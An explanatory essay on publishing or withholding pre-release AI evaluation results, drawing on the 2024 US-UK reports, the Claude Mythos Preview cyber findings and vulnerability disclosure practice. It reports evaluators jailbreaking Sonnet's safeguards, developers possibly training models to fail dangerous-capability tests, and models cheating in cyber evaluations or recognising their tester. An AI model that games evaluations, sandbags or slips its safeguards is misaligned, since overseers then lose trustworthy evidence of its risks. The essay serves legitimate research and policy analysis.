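# Publishing or Withholding the Results of Required Pre-Release AI Evaluations

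## What an evaluation report contains and who could read it

A pre-release evaluation tests an AI model's abilities, safeguards or behaviour before its public release. The developer, the company or group that trains the model and decides to release it, usually runs its own tests. An outside evaluator, either a government body or an independent organisation, often tests the model too. In the United States the government body is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) until 2025 and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. After the testing,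 someone has to decide who can see the results, and this decision is hardest when the results are bad.

Evaluators look mainly for abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists help with chemical and biological misuse, help with cyberattacks, the ability to carry out long chains of actions without a human, and effects on people such as manipulation of their beliefs. It also lists the strength of safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as trained refusals and filters. Some tests, such as question sets that a second AI model marks against an expert's rubric, take only a few days. For cyber skills, evaluators often set "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Specialists may also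 spend hours trying to get dangerous help from the model. The most expensive studies compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

An adverse finding is a result that counts against release, such as a dangerous ability or a safeguard that fails. Deciding that a result is adverse takes judgement as well as a score. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 model, it solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges within ten tries, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. The two institutes declined to say whether that was bad, and told readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. UK AISI considers the science too young for an outside test to certify that a model is safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise holds that current tests cannot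 rule out a given harmful ability. A clean result therefore means that the evaluators did not find the danger with the time and tools they had. An adverse result is usually firmer evidence, because the evaluators saw the model use the ability or saw the safeguard fail.

### Required and voluntary tests

The EU and China require evaluation by law. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees compliance. China requires a security assessment before many AI services can open to the public.

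The American and British tests are voluntary. OpenAI calls its agreements with both governments' institutes voluntary, and the joint US–UK tests of 2024 rested on similar arrangements. The US framework of 2026 is also voluntary. In Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, President Trump asked developers to give the government 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order stops short of formal licensing. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released the text by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

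Developers may have less freedom in practice than the word "voluntary" suggests. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three proposals in Congress that would let a new regulator evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. One would require approval before any release, which in their view would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Still, developers that volunteer can stop. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in September that UK AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies. An evaluator that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to limit what it publishes.

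Legally required evaluations are not necessarily more public than voluntary ones. EU law requires evaluation but places what the authorities obtain under a duty of confidentiality. The voluntary American agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency, as the Congressional Research Service points out, but the two institutes published long reports in 2024.

### The layers of a report

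An evaluator can disclose information at several fairly distinct levels of detail. The least revealing disclosure states only that a test took place, giving the model, the evaluator and the dates. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, consider this option for reviewers who work inside AI companies and warn that it can create a false sense of security. Readers who learn only that a model was tested may assume that it passed.

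The verdict, which might be a risk level such as "high" or a grade, reveals more. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) rates how well AI systems withstand attempts to get round their safeguards, and it reports little more than a verdict for individual systems. It gives each system an overall grade and a figure for how far its resilience falls short, but does not publish the system's results by type of hazard or type of attack.

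Scores give the share of tasks that the model solved, ideally with a margin of error and a comparison with people or older models. They mean little without the methods. In the o1 report, the American evaluators disclosed that the model had ten attempts at each challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt. Both institutes explained that they had adapted their software to cope with the model's formatting errors and had spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost. A reader who knows this can see that the 45% score may understate what the model could do. Few published results include this much detail. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the work. Some methods are sensitive, however, and the *Singapore Consensus*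 singles out techniques for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system.

The tasks and the model's outputs are a level of detail below the methods. UK AISI tested o1 on 47 cyber challenges, 32 of which it developed privately and 15 of which it took from public sources. US AISI's specialists read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did, with experts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, and the National Security Agency (NSA). A transcript of a successful attack on a real system is close to a set of instructions for repeating the attack.

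From the developer's point of view, the most revealing facts are those about the model's design, including its architecture, its training data and the standing instructions the developer gives it. Evaluators do not always receive them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that access to training data helps an evaluator infer which dangerous abilities a model may have learned, but puts intellectual property and security at risk. A public report can describe a danger quite fully while including almost none of these design details.

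### The readers

The developer nearly always reads the report first, since it can fix the model or hold it back. US AISI and UK AISI, for example, gave OpenAI their initial findings before o1's release. A regulator may read it next. In Europe, this is the AI Office, which receives a Model Report describing a model's risks and tests from each company that has signed the EU's code of practice. Other agencies may also need to know the results, as CISA and the NSA did, and so may allied governments, though their access is less certain.

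Other readers have no part in AI regulation but must repair the systems that a model can break, such as the maker of a web browser or the operator of a hospital network. Vetted researchers can check whether the evaluators tested properly. Legislators need evidence to decide what the rules should be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that writing rules too early may entrench bad policy, while writing them too late may leave people exposed. The public, which includes customers, journalists and voters, comes last in most schemes.

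These readers want different documents. For the 2024 test of an Anthropic model, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gave general readers a short overview, with a separate technical report for specialists. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the testing centre's parent body.) The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of a biological evaluation by audience. The public gets the research question, the general methods, the headline results and the limitations. Trusted agencies, researchers and other developers also get detailed methods and full accounts of how an attack might unfold. Specific weaknesses in a model go only to those who must act on them, until the weaknesses are fixed or a set period ends. The Forum suggests a period of 12 months.

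The scheme is sensible in outline, but the Forum is an association of AI developers, and its tiers of disclosure change with the evaluation's result. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most potentially harmful information private and publish little beyond an overall risk level, so the public would learn least when the results are most worrying. Developers' own policies can also limit disclosure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one under which the developer expects to tell governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk, but keeps discretion over what to tell them and makes no commitment to share evaluation reports with the public.

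### Scrutiny, hazard and trade secrets

The main reason to trust a published test is that people who had no part in it can check it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, argue that good public evidence protects against too much caution as well as too little. They cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. The US government crashes cars into walls to test their safety and publishes the data, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with CAISI, which has stopped publishing. When developers decide for themselves, only some publish results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 4 of 13 companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at release.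 One reason it suggests is that high ability scores help sell a model, while risk findings may invite lawsuits.

One argument against publication is that a report may contain hazardous detail, the part of a result that would help someone cause harm, such as an unpatched software flaw or a working method. The Frontier Model Forum also worries that a report may alert people to a misuse they had not thought of. Because nobody can take back a published result, MLCommons judged each disclosure by the worst harm it could realistically do, not the typical harm. Withholding is risky too, because developers could call a result hazardous when it is only embarrassing. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and publish that party's statement. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety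 and Alignment Research* (2026) asks only for a public statement that something is missing and the basic reason, so that outsiders can contest the decision without seeing the contents.

The remaining objection concerns trade secrets, commercially valuable information that the law protects because its owner keeps it secret. An unreleased model is one of a developer's most valuable assets, and the Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the American scheme may face probing questions about architecture and training data. UK AISI limits access to staff who need it and gives each company and each test a code name. Redaction, the removal of specified passages before publication, is the usual way to protect secrets in the public version. Charnock and colleagues would let developers redact sensitive information but never a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and would have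 the evaluator state whether the gaps affect the conclusions. That seems right. Customers may learn a good deal from the sentence "the safeguards failed", and the developer may well lose business over it, but the sentence reveals no trade secret and gives rivals very little to copy.

### One finding, divided among its readers

Suppose that three weeks before a model's release, an evaluator finds that it can break into hospital networks through an unknown flaw in a widely used remote-access program, and that a certain wording of the request defeats its refusals. The evaluator could divide this finding as follows.

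| Layer | What it would hold | Who could have it at once |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Name of the model, evaluator, dates | Everyone |
| Verdict | High cyber risk; safeguards inadequate | Developer, regulator, other agencies, legislators, probably the public |
| Scores | Broke into 7 of 10 practice networks; refusals failed in 18 of 20 attempts | The same readers |
| Methods | Tools, number of attempts, hours of expert help | Public in outline; vetted researchers in full |
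| Tasks and outputs | The flaw, the working attack, the wording that defeats the refusals | The program's maker and the cyber-defence agency for the flaw; the developer for the wording |
| Design facts | Training data behind the ability | Developer, and evaluator or regulator if they have access |

Even within a single layer, different readers can need different parts. The maker of the remote-access program needs to know the flaw but not the wording, and the developer can fix the refusals without a copy of the attack. The evaluator might also set an embargo, a fixed period during which some readers have the finding but nobody publishes it, and release the technical account once hospitals have installed the fix.

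The most contestable entry is the public verdict, because attackers could learn from it which model to try. The Frontier Model Forum would withhold the name of a model with a serious exploitable weakness in biology, unless the model were already public. This concern is weak before release, when hardly anyone outside the company can use the model, but it grows on release day if the model's refusals still fail.

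Timing matters more for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies or force a fix onto them. The right reader can still stop the release if they see a finding beforehand, but afterward they can only warn people.

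## The joint US–UK test reports of 2024

In late 2024 the American and British institutes published detailed results of tests they had run on two leading models before their release. Their report on the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on November 19, four weeks after Anthropic released the model on October 22. Their report on o1 came out on December 18, 13 days after OpenAI released the model on December 5. Each time the institutes published a short summary and a technical report, which was about 50 pages long for Sonnet and about 35 for o1.

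UK AISI had already tested models before release without publishing its findings. Its *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) mentioned one such test, on a model it did not name, and said the institute would share more "in due course". UK AISI also tested the earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, and passed its results to US AISI. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post that quotes Anthropic on this test, guessed that UK AISI had only the shallowest access, because Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned deeper access. This is an argument from silence, but outsiders had little other evidence. The institute's public index of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists no report on the June test.

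### Access, and what the developers learned

US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests and compared methods and interpretations with each other. They said they had access for a limited period before release but gave no dates. In October 2024, UK AISI estimated that a round of automated tests, including checks and reporting, takes one to two weeks and that the deepest studies take several weeks. Because users have no time limit, the institutes expected them to find ways to get more capability out of both models than the evaluators had.

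Staff first tried each model on practice tasks, read the output for faults in their own software or instructions, and fixed these before running the real tests. With o1, some faults remained after the full run, so staff fixed those and ran everything again.

The version of o1 that US AISI and UK AISI tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. For Sonnet, US AISI also had a "helpful-only" version that did not refuse harmful requests and that Anthropic never released. US AISI used it to grade the ordinary model's answers, because a model with normal refusals might have refused to grade them.

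The institutes shared findings with both Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The technical reports call these "initial findings", while the public summaries call them "the findings". The institutes did not date these exchanges, list what they sent or record any reply. OpenAI's own document on o1's tests and risks mentioned that the two institutes had evaluated a version of the model, but left out the results, which customers could not learn until December 18.

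### The scores

The institutes tested both models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They tested safeguards only for Sonnet. For comparison, they ran the same tests on similar models already on the market ("reference models"). The table gives the main scores outside biology, with the best reference model's score in brackets.

| Skill | Evaluator and test | Upgraded Sonnet | o1 |
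|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | US AISI, 40 public challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level | UK AISI, public and private challenges | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking, "apprentice" level | UK AISI, public and private challenges | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving an AI model | US AISI, public tasks | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
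| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The hacking scores are the share of challenges the model solved at least once in ten attempts. On UK AISI's scale, an apprentice has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. In the scores for improving an AI model, 0% means no improvement and 100% means the best result any human has achieved.

US AISI and UK AISI judged o1 largely on a par with existing models in their public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, except in cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that no reference model could. Sonnet's clearest gain was in general reasoning.

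Many of the other gaps in the table are too small to mean much. The upgraded Sonnet solved 36% of UK AISI's 14 apprentice-level challenges in November and 46% of 13 in December, when UK AISI used it as a reference model for o1. Sonnet's score on improving AI models fell from 57% to 49% in December, after US AISI changed the number of attempts and the limits on each one. If a model's score can move by eight or ten points between reports, a ten-point gap between two models on a dozen tasks is weak evidence that one is more dangerous.

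In biology, US AISI used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test of practical research skills. Sonnet scored well below human experts on three of them and about the same on reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. o1 scored below the experts on everything except tables, but it matched them on molecular cloning when US AISI asked it each question 20 times and took its most common answer. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests on o1.

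The institutes were frank about the limits of this work. Most of UK AISI's hacking challenges were at its two lowest skill levels, and none was at the level of a state-backed team. US AISI's biology questions covered ordinary laboratory work and left out knowledge of biological weapons. UK AISI admitted that it had not run some of Sonnet's software tasks the intended number of times and may have counted some technical faults as model failures.

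US AISI's limit of 100 messages per hacking attempt probably affected o1's results more than Sonnet's. Halving the limit lowered Sonnet's success rate by less than one percentage point, whereas o1 kept solving challenges after the other models had levelled off. In 2026 UK AISI found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress.

### What the institutes published and what they held back

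The institutes published detailed scores for both models but no verdict on either. For each of US AISI's 40 hacking challenges, US AISI and UK AISI gave the challenge's name, the time the first human team took to solve it, and each model's success rate. They also described their methods in enough detail for a specialist to build something similar. For Sonnet, US AISI even published the full instructions it gave the automated marker.

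The institutes disclosed less about the tasks and outputs. UK AISI gave one-line descriptions of six of its 47 hacking challenges and described a few more that it had reviewed by hand. Neither institute published transcripts. The o1 report lists the topics that experts from CISA and the NSA commented on after reading the transcripts, such as how realistic the challenges were, but not their opinions. It contains nothing on o1's architecture or training data, and the Sonnet report contains nothing on Sonnet's design.

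UK AISI described one worrying ability without giving details that a reader could copy. It found that o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, could warn a user when a hacking technique might set off a network's alarms and advise on how to avoid triggering them. It expected o1 to be able to do the same.

The largest gap is in biology, where only the American results are public for both Sonnet and o1. In both reports, the institutes wrote only that UK AISI "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results are for Anthropic model* (2024) reported the gap on the day of the Sonnet report but did not explain it.

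The closest thing to a reason for the missing biology results is a general policy that UK AISI published in February 2024. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, the institute said it aimed to publish a selection of its results, with restrictions on information that was proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. Any of the three could apply to biology. National security is the most likely, since the institute was by then working with government experts on the most dangerous abilities, but UK AISI has not confirmed it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the missing results were alarming, reassuring or merely awkward to explain without revealing the questions. The institutes said they shared findings before release and made no exception for biology, so Anthropic and OpenAI may well have seen the missing results.

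### The finding on Sonnet's safeguards

The clearest adverse finding in either report was that both institutes routinely got past Sonnet's safeguards using jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's refusals. Many of the methods were already public. UK AISI had developed one of the methods against the June version of Sonnet, and it worked unchanged on the October version. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person from getting answers to harmful requests. The institutes labelled the jailbreaks with numbers and letters and withheld the wording.

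The o1 report has no section on safeguards, and the institutes did not explain why. Since the version they tested lacked some of o1's final protective measures, results on its safeguards might have been of little use in judging the public product.

The institutes published their report too late to affect the release of Sonnet. Anthropic had their initial findings before it released the model on October 22, and people had been using it for four weeks when the report came out on November 19. Neither institute recorded a fix to the safeguards, and UK AISI's index of posts lists no later test of whether the same jailbreaks still worked. A September 2025 post in the index describes continuing voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve the security of their models. Such private cooperation may have improved the safeguards more than the report did, but there is no public evidence either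 way.

The report did give two governments' confirmation that a named product had a known weakness. NIST told general readers that the jailbreaks had got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. It added that this matched earlier research on other AI systems and that developers may have further protections outside the model. A company building a service on Sonnet could conclude that it needed protections of its own. Advocates could use the finding too. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* argued that the results raised "alarming questions" about AI safety and showed the importance of US AISI's work. These benefits were modest, but publishing the report added little risk. Attackers could learn from it that jailbreaks worked on Sonnet, but they could already have learned this by trying the public ones.

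### The British results of April 2024

By contrast, UK AISI had not named the models in its first published results. In April 2024 it tested five models that were already publicly available, and in May it released headline findings in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow and disclosed only that they came from "major labs". Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) points out that outsiders could not tell which models these were, or whether the institute had tested the latest versions. Each developer received detailed findings about its own model.

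Several of the models answered more than 600 privately written questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. The best ones solved over half of the hacking challenges meant for high-school students but struggled with those for university students. None completed a software task that would take a human expert many hours. All the models tested for safeguards were highly vulnerable to simple jailbreaks.

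The missing names hardly mattered for that last finding, because it applied to every model, but they mattered more where the models differed. Without any jailbreak, most models complied with few harmful questions, but Green complied with up to 28% of those in UK AISI's private set. Green's developer could act on that figure, but Green's customers had no way of knowing that it described the model they were using.

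The April exercise also makes the later lack of biology scores look odder. In May, UK AISI published biology scores for unnamed models, but when it named the models in November and December, it left those scores out. It may have considered biology scores harmless only while readers couldn't connect them with a product. By the end of 2024 it was also planning or running more realistic tests, whose results could have been more sensitive than quiz scores. UK AISI could have given either explanation in one sentence.

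### Why evaluators keep some tests secret

Publishing the tests, unlike publishing only the scores, can make later results unreliable. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet. If a hacking challenge and its solution are online, a model's training data may include both, and the model can then solve the challenge from memory. Evaluators call this contamination, and it makes a model look more capable than it is. A developer can also deliberately train a model on tasks like those in a test.

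A developer has a reason to want a low score on tests of dangerous abilities. If it knew the questions, it could train its model to fail them, or to refuse the exact harmful requests in a published test while still answering slightly different ones. The UK's AI Security Institute has raised the concern that people might manipulate AI systems to fail particular tasks, and it gave the risk of manipulation as its reason for keeping the details of its methods confidential. Contamination and gaming can therefore push a score in opposite directions, and a reader who sees only the score cannot correct for either.

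UK AISI's main defence against leaked solutions was to mix public tasks with private ones. In April 2024 it commissioned ten new hacking challenges, and the models did about as well on these as on the public ones. UK AISI took this as a sign that leaks did not explain the scores. Sonnet faced the same mix of challenges as o1 and did slightly worse on the private ones. Leaked solutions would produce that pattern, but the private challenges may also have been harder. US AISI and UK AISI called the comparison highly uncertain and did not repeat it in the o1 report.

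US AISI relied on public test sets to measure abilities, which makes its work easier for other researchers to repeat but also leaves its scores more exposed to contamination. For o1, it rewrote 200 multiple-choice questions about DNA and protein sequences so that the model had to produce the answer itself, and scores generally fell. US AISI did this to check whether models had been picking answers by elimination, but the new wording also partly addresses contamination because it makes memorised answers less useful.

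A summary of the private tasks can give readers some of the information that secrecy withholds. UK AISI published the number of private challenges, the skills they covered, their difficulty and a few short descriptions. Readers can use this to judge roughly what a score of 90% means, and developers learn little that they could train on. Summaries that combine many models reveal even less about the test. In December 2025 UK AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of evaluations. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the report as a shared evidence base for government, industry and researchers. Trends are useful for making policy, but someone deciding whether to rely on a particular model needs that model's results.

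Private tasks do not prevent every kind of gaming. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Three months earlier it reported that an AI agent running on its research platform had identified the institute by name. A model that can work out who is testing it, or find a shortcut to the answer, can do so even on an unpublished task. Catching this requires reading the transcripts, which in 2024 only the evaluators and the experts they invited could do.

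### What an outsider could check

Careful readers without access to the models could find errors in the reports only because the institutes had published detailed results. The o1 report's opening list of findings gives o1's score on apprentice-level hacking as 46%, level with the best reference model, but the body of the report and the public summary both give 36%, ten points behind that model. The lower figure is probably the intended one. The Sonnet report's list of findings gives the best reference model's score on improving AI models as 48%, but the nine task scores printed later average 46%. The o1 report describes the same test as having nine tasks but prints scores for eight. These errors do not overturn the institutes' broad conclusions.

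A researcher with an ordinary customer account could also run the 40 public hacking challenges or the LAB-Bench questions on the released models. The results would show whether 45% was roughly right for the released version of o1. A different score would not prove the institutes wrong, because they had tested earlier versions and modified the public test software.

Outsiders could not repeat UK AISI's work on its private challenges or reproduce the exact jailbreaks. They also could not repeat US AISI's marking of Sonnet's answers, even with the published instructions, because US AISI used the helpful-only version of Sonnet as the marker, and Anthropic had kept that version private. In May 2024 UK AISI had said it was setting up an external panel to review its future publications, but neither joint report mentions such a review. The institutes also published no before-and-after comparison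 of either model, so outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic or OpenAI changed anything after hearing the initial findings.

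## Claude Mythos Preview and the cryptography findings of 2026

The joint reports of 2024 contained little that an attacker could use. By 2026, developers were testing models that found previously unknown flaws in real software and, later, in the mathematics of encryption. Publishing is much harder to justify in these cases, because a full account of such a test would partly be a list of systems to attack.

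People who warn that publishing results helps attackers may be worried about four kinds of information. A result can reveal that an ability exists, such as the ability to break into a web browser. It can reveal how strong the ability is, usually through a score. It can also reveal the instructions, tools and computing budget that testers used to bring the ability out, or which real systems are open to attack now. An attacker can use a named flaw in running software without access to the model, but needs that model or a similar one to use advice on bringing out an ability. An attacker may learn little from a score beyond which model to try.

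### What Anthropic published in April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a scheme that gave the model to partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building exploits, or working attacks that use a flaw, as one of the main reasons for the restriction. Anthropic published much of this adverse finding on the day of the announcement.

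Anthropic disclosed that the ability existed and how strong it was. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It also described a repeat of an earlier experiment on flaws that Firefox's makers had already fixed. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had built working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview built 181. According to a footnote, the test left out some of the browser's normal protections. Anthropic engineers with no security training had also asked the model for an attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

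Carlini and colleagues also outlined how they got the model to show this ability. Secrecy would probably have gained little, since their set-up was simple and anyone with the model would have tried something like it. Anthropic was more careful with its better tools, the custom instructions and software that it and its partners had built. In May it offered these on request to the security teams of qualifying customers.

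Anthropic withheld nearly everything about systems that were still open to attack. In April, more than 99% of the flaws Claude Mythos Preview had found were unpatched, so the technical accounts covered only a few of the patched ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims difficult to verify.

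Their partial remedy was to publish a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file, for each of several secret documents. Nobody can work back from the hash to the file or later produce a different file with the same hash. When Anthropic eventually publishes a document, readers can compute its hash and confirm that the company had that exact document in April and did not invent or rewrite the finding afterwards. Until then, the hash proves very little and doesn't help outsiders judge the finding, because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the file could be empty.

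### How outsiders checked the claims

Calling a model dangerous also advertises it, and sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. The first substantial outside evidence came from the British government. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours and 32 steps to take over. Mythos Preview was the first model to take it over completely, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

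UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute published the scores, the computing budget and these limits, but disclosed no flaw in any real product. In 2024 it had published results on named models days or weeks after their release. This time it published them while the model was still restricted.

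The fullest check was *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which the research group Epoch AI published on June 11, 2026. Epoch combined about fifteen sets of cyber tests into one index, using scores from UK AISI's charts, developers' documents and public leaderboards. The tests mostly measured skill at building exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

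Epoch could also explain why some people had thought the two models equal. They had seen results for an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the version partners received in April. Many of the tests were also so easy for both models that the scores bunched near the maximum. If the public had received only a verdict of "high cyber risk" for each model, nobody outside could have identified these causes.

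Epoch AI was less convinced by the other half of Anthropic's claim, that the model was also much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on them. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

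Epoch could make this useful correction only because the scores were public. But it had to leave another result out of its index because UK AISI had reported that the April version completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts without giving the average number of steps. Epoch also could not confirm how XBOW, a security company, had run its private test.

There is little apparent harm to weigh against the benefits of publication. Attackers could learn from the scores that Mythos Preview was worth stealing or imitating, but they could have guessed that from the announcement. Victims seldom learn what gave an attacker the idea, so a few months without reported harm would not prove that publication was harmless. Still, nothing in UK AISI's scores or Epoch's index would help someone break into a computer.

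### Private notice, repair, then publication

Anthropic handled the flaws themselves under a long-standing convention called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder first tells the software's maker privately, and the maker then has a fixed period, usually 90 days, to write a patch before the finder publishes. If a patch comes early, the finder normally waits about 45 days after its release so that users can install it. OpenAI has a similar policy for flaws its tools find in other people's software, and it discloses them privately by default.

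The deadline pressures a maker that would rather leave a flaw unfixed, but it also causes disputes. Tech Brew describes one between Google and Microsoft in 2015, after Google applied its 90-day limit rigidly and disclosed a flaw.

Mythos Preview strained this arrangement because finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. In its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all kinds and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight.

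Deadlines also slipped, according to the security company VulnCheck, which complained in June that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without being made public. An embargo is much weaker if the finder can quietly extend it than if it has a public end date.

Anthropic's public ledger of hashes at least makes such delays visible. The ledger shows only a hash and a date until the maintainer is told of the flaw. It adds the severity once the report has gone out, and the name of the software and the type of flaw when the disclosure period closes. An evaluator could treat an adverse finding about a model the same way, publishing the verdict and scores immediately and the sensitive parts on a schedule.

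The companies in Project Glasswing initially asked for confidentiality agreements, which kept useful findings from others who ran similar systems. Anthropic loosened the agreements in May. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, regulators had privately pressed for such a change because the programme excluded most of the authorities that supervise banks.

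Anthropic will shorten the period for flaws it reports on or after January 1, 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others and 7 for any that attackers are already using. Full technical details would normally follow about 30 days after a patch.

### When earlier publication does more good than harm

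The length of an embargo should depend on how long it takes to get a fix in place and how many attackers know about the flaw in the meantime. Suppose every hospital installs the fix for the flaw in its remote-access program on the same day. Using invented figures, private notice gets the fix in place after 40 days, with roughly two weeks for the patch and the rest for installation. If the evaluator publishes everything at once, alarm speeds up the work and the fix is in place after 20 days, but many more attackers know about the flaw during that time.

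| | Private notice | Everything published at once |
|---|---|---|
| Days until the fix is in place | 40 | 20 |
| Hospitals broken into per day | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total break-ins | 4 | 20 |

Publishing spares the hospitals 20 days of exposure at the low rate, which avoids 2 break-ins, but it raises the rate by 0.9 a day for the other 20 days, which causes 18. The evaluator should therefore not publish.

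Now suppose attackers have already found the flaw on their own and are breaking into 0.6 hospitals a day. Private notice then leads to 24 break-ins and publication still leads to 20, so publishing is better. The two options are equal at 0.5 a day. Publishing is better whenever it shortens the repair time by a larger factor than it raises the rate of attack. The result in this example therefore depends on how many attackers already know about the flaw or soon will. Nobody can observe that number directly, but it must rise as more people get models that can find such flaws, which favours shorter embargoes like Anthropic's new ones.

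The answer also depends on what the evaluator publishes. Suppose it issues only a warning that a model can break into hospital networks and that hospitals should install updates quickly. If the warning raises the attack rate from 0.1 to 0.12 a day and cuts the repair time from 40 days to 30, the number of break-ins falls from 4 to 3.6. The gain is small, but the warning doesn't have to speed up repairs very much to be worth giving.

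A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview, given a public record of a flaw and the change that fixed it, could build a working exploit with no human help. This used to take skilled researchers days or weeks. The time between a patch's release and its installation has therefore become more dangerous, even when the person who found the flaw publishes nothing.

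### Three disclosures about cryptography

Coordinated disclosure depends on somebody being able to write a patch. But when the weakness is in the mathematics of an encryption method, there may be no single owner responsible for fixing it, and the fix may be to move everyone to a different method. Anthropic made three disclosures of such weaknesses within five months, the last jointly with OpenAI, and handled them quite differently.

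| Disclosure | Who knew first | What became public | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July 28 | HAWK's designers, then US government and industry | The full attack | The designers withdrew HAWK |
| Lattice papers, November 30 | Unclear | Full papers | Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical |
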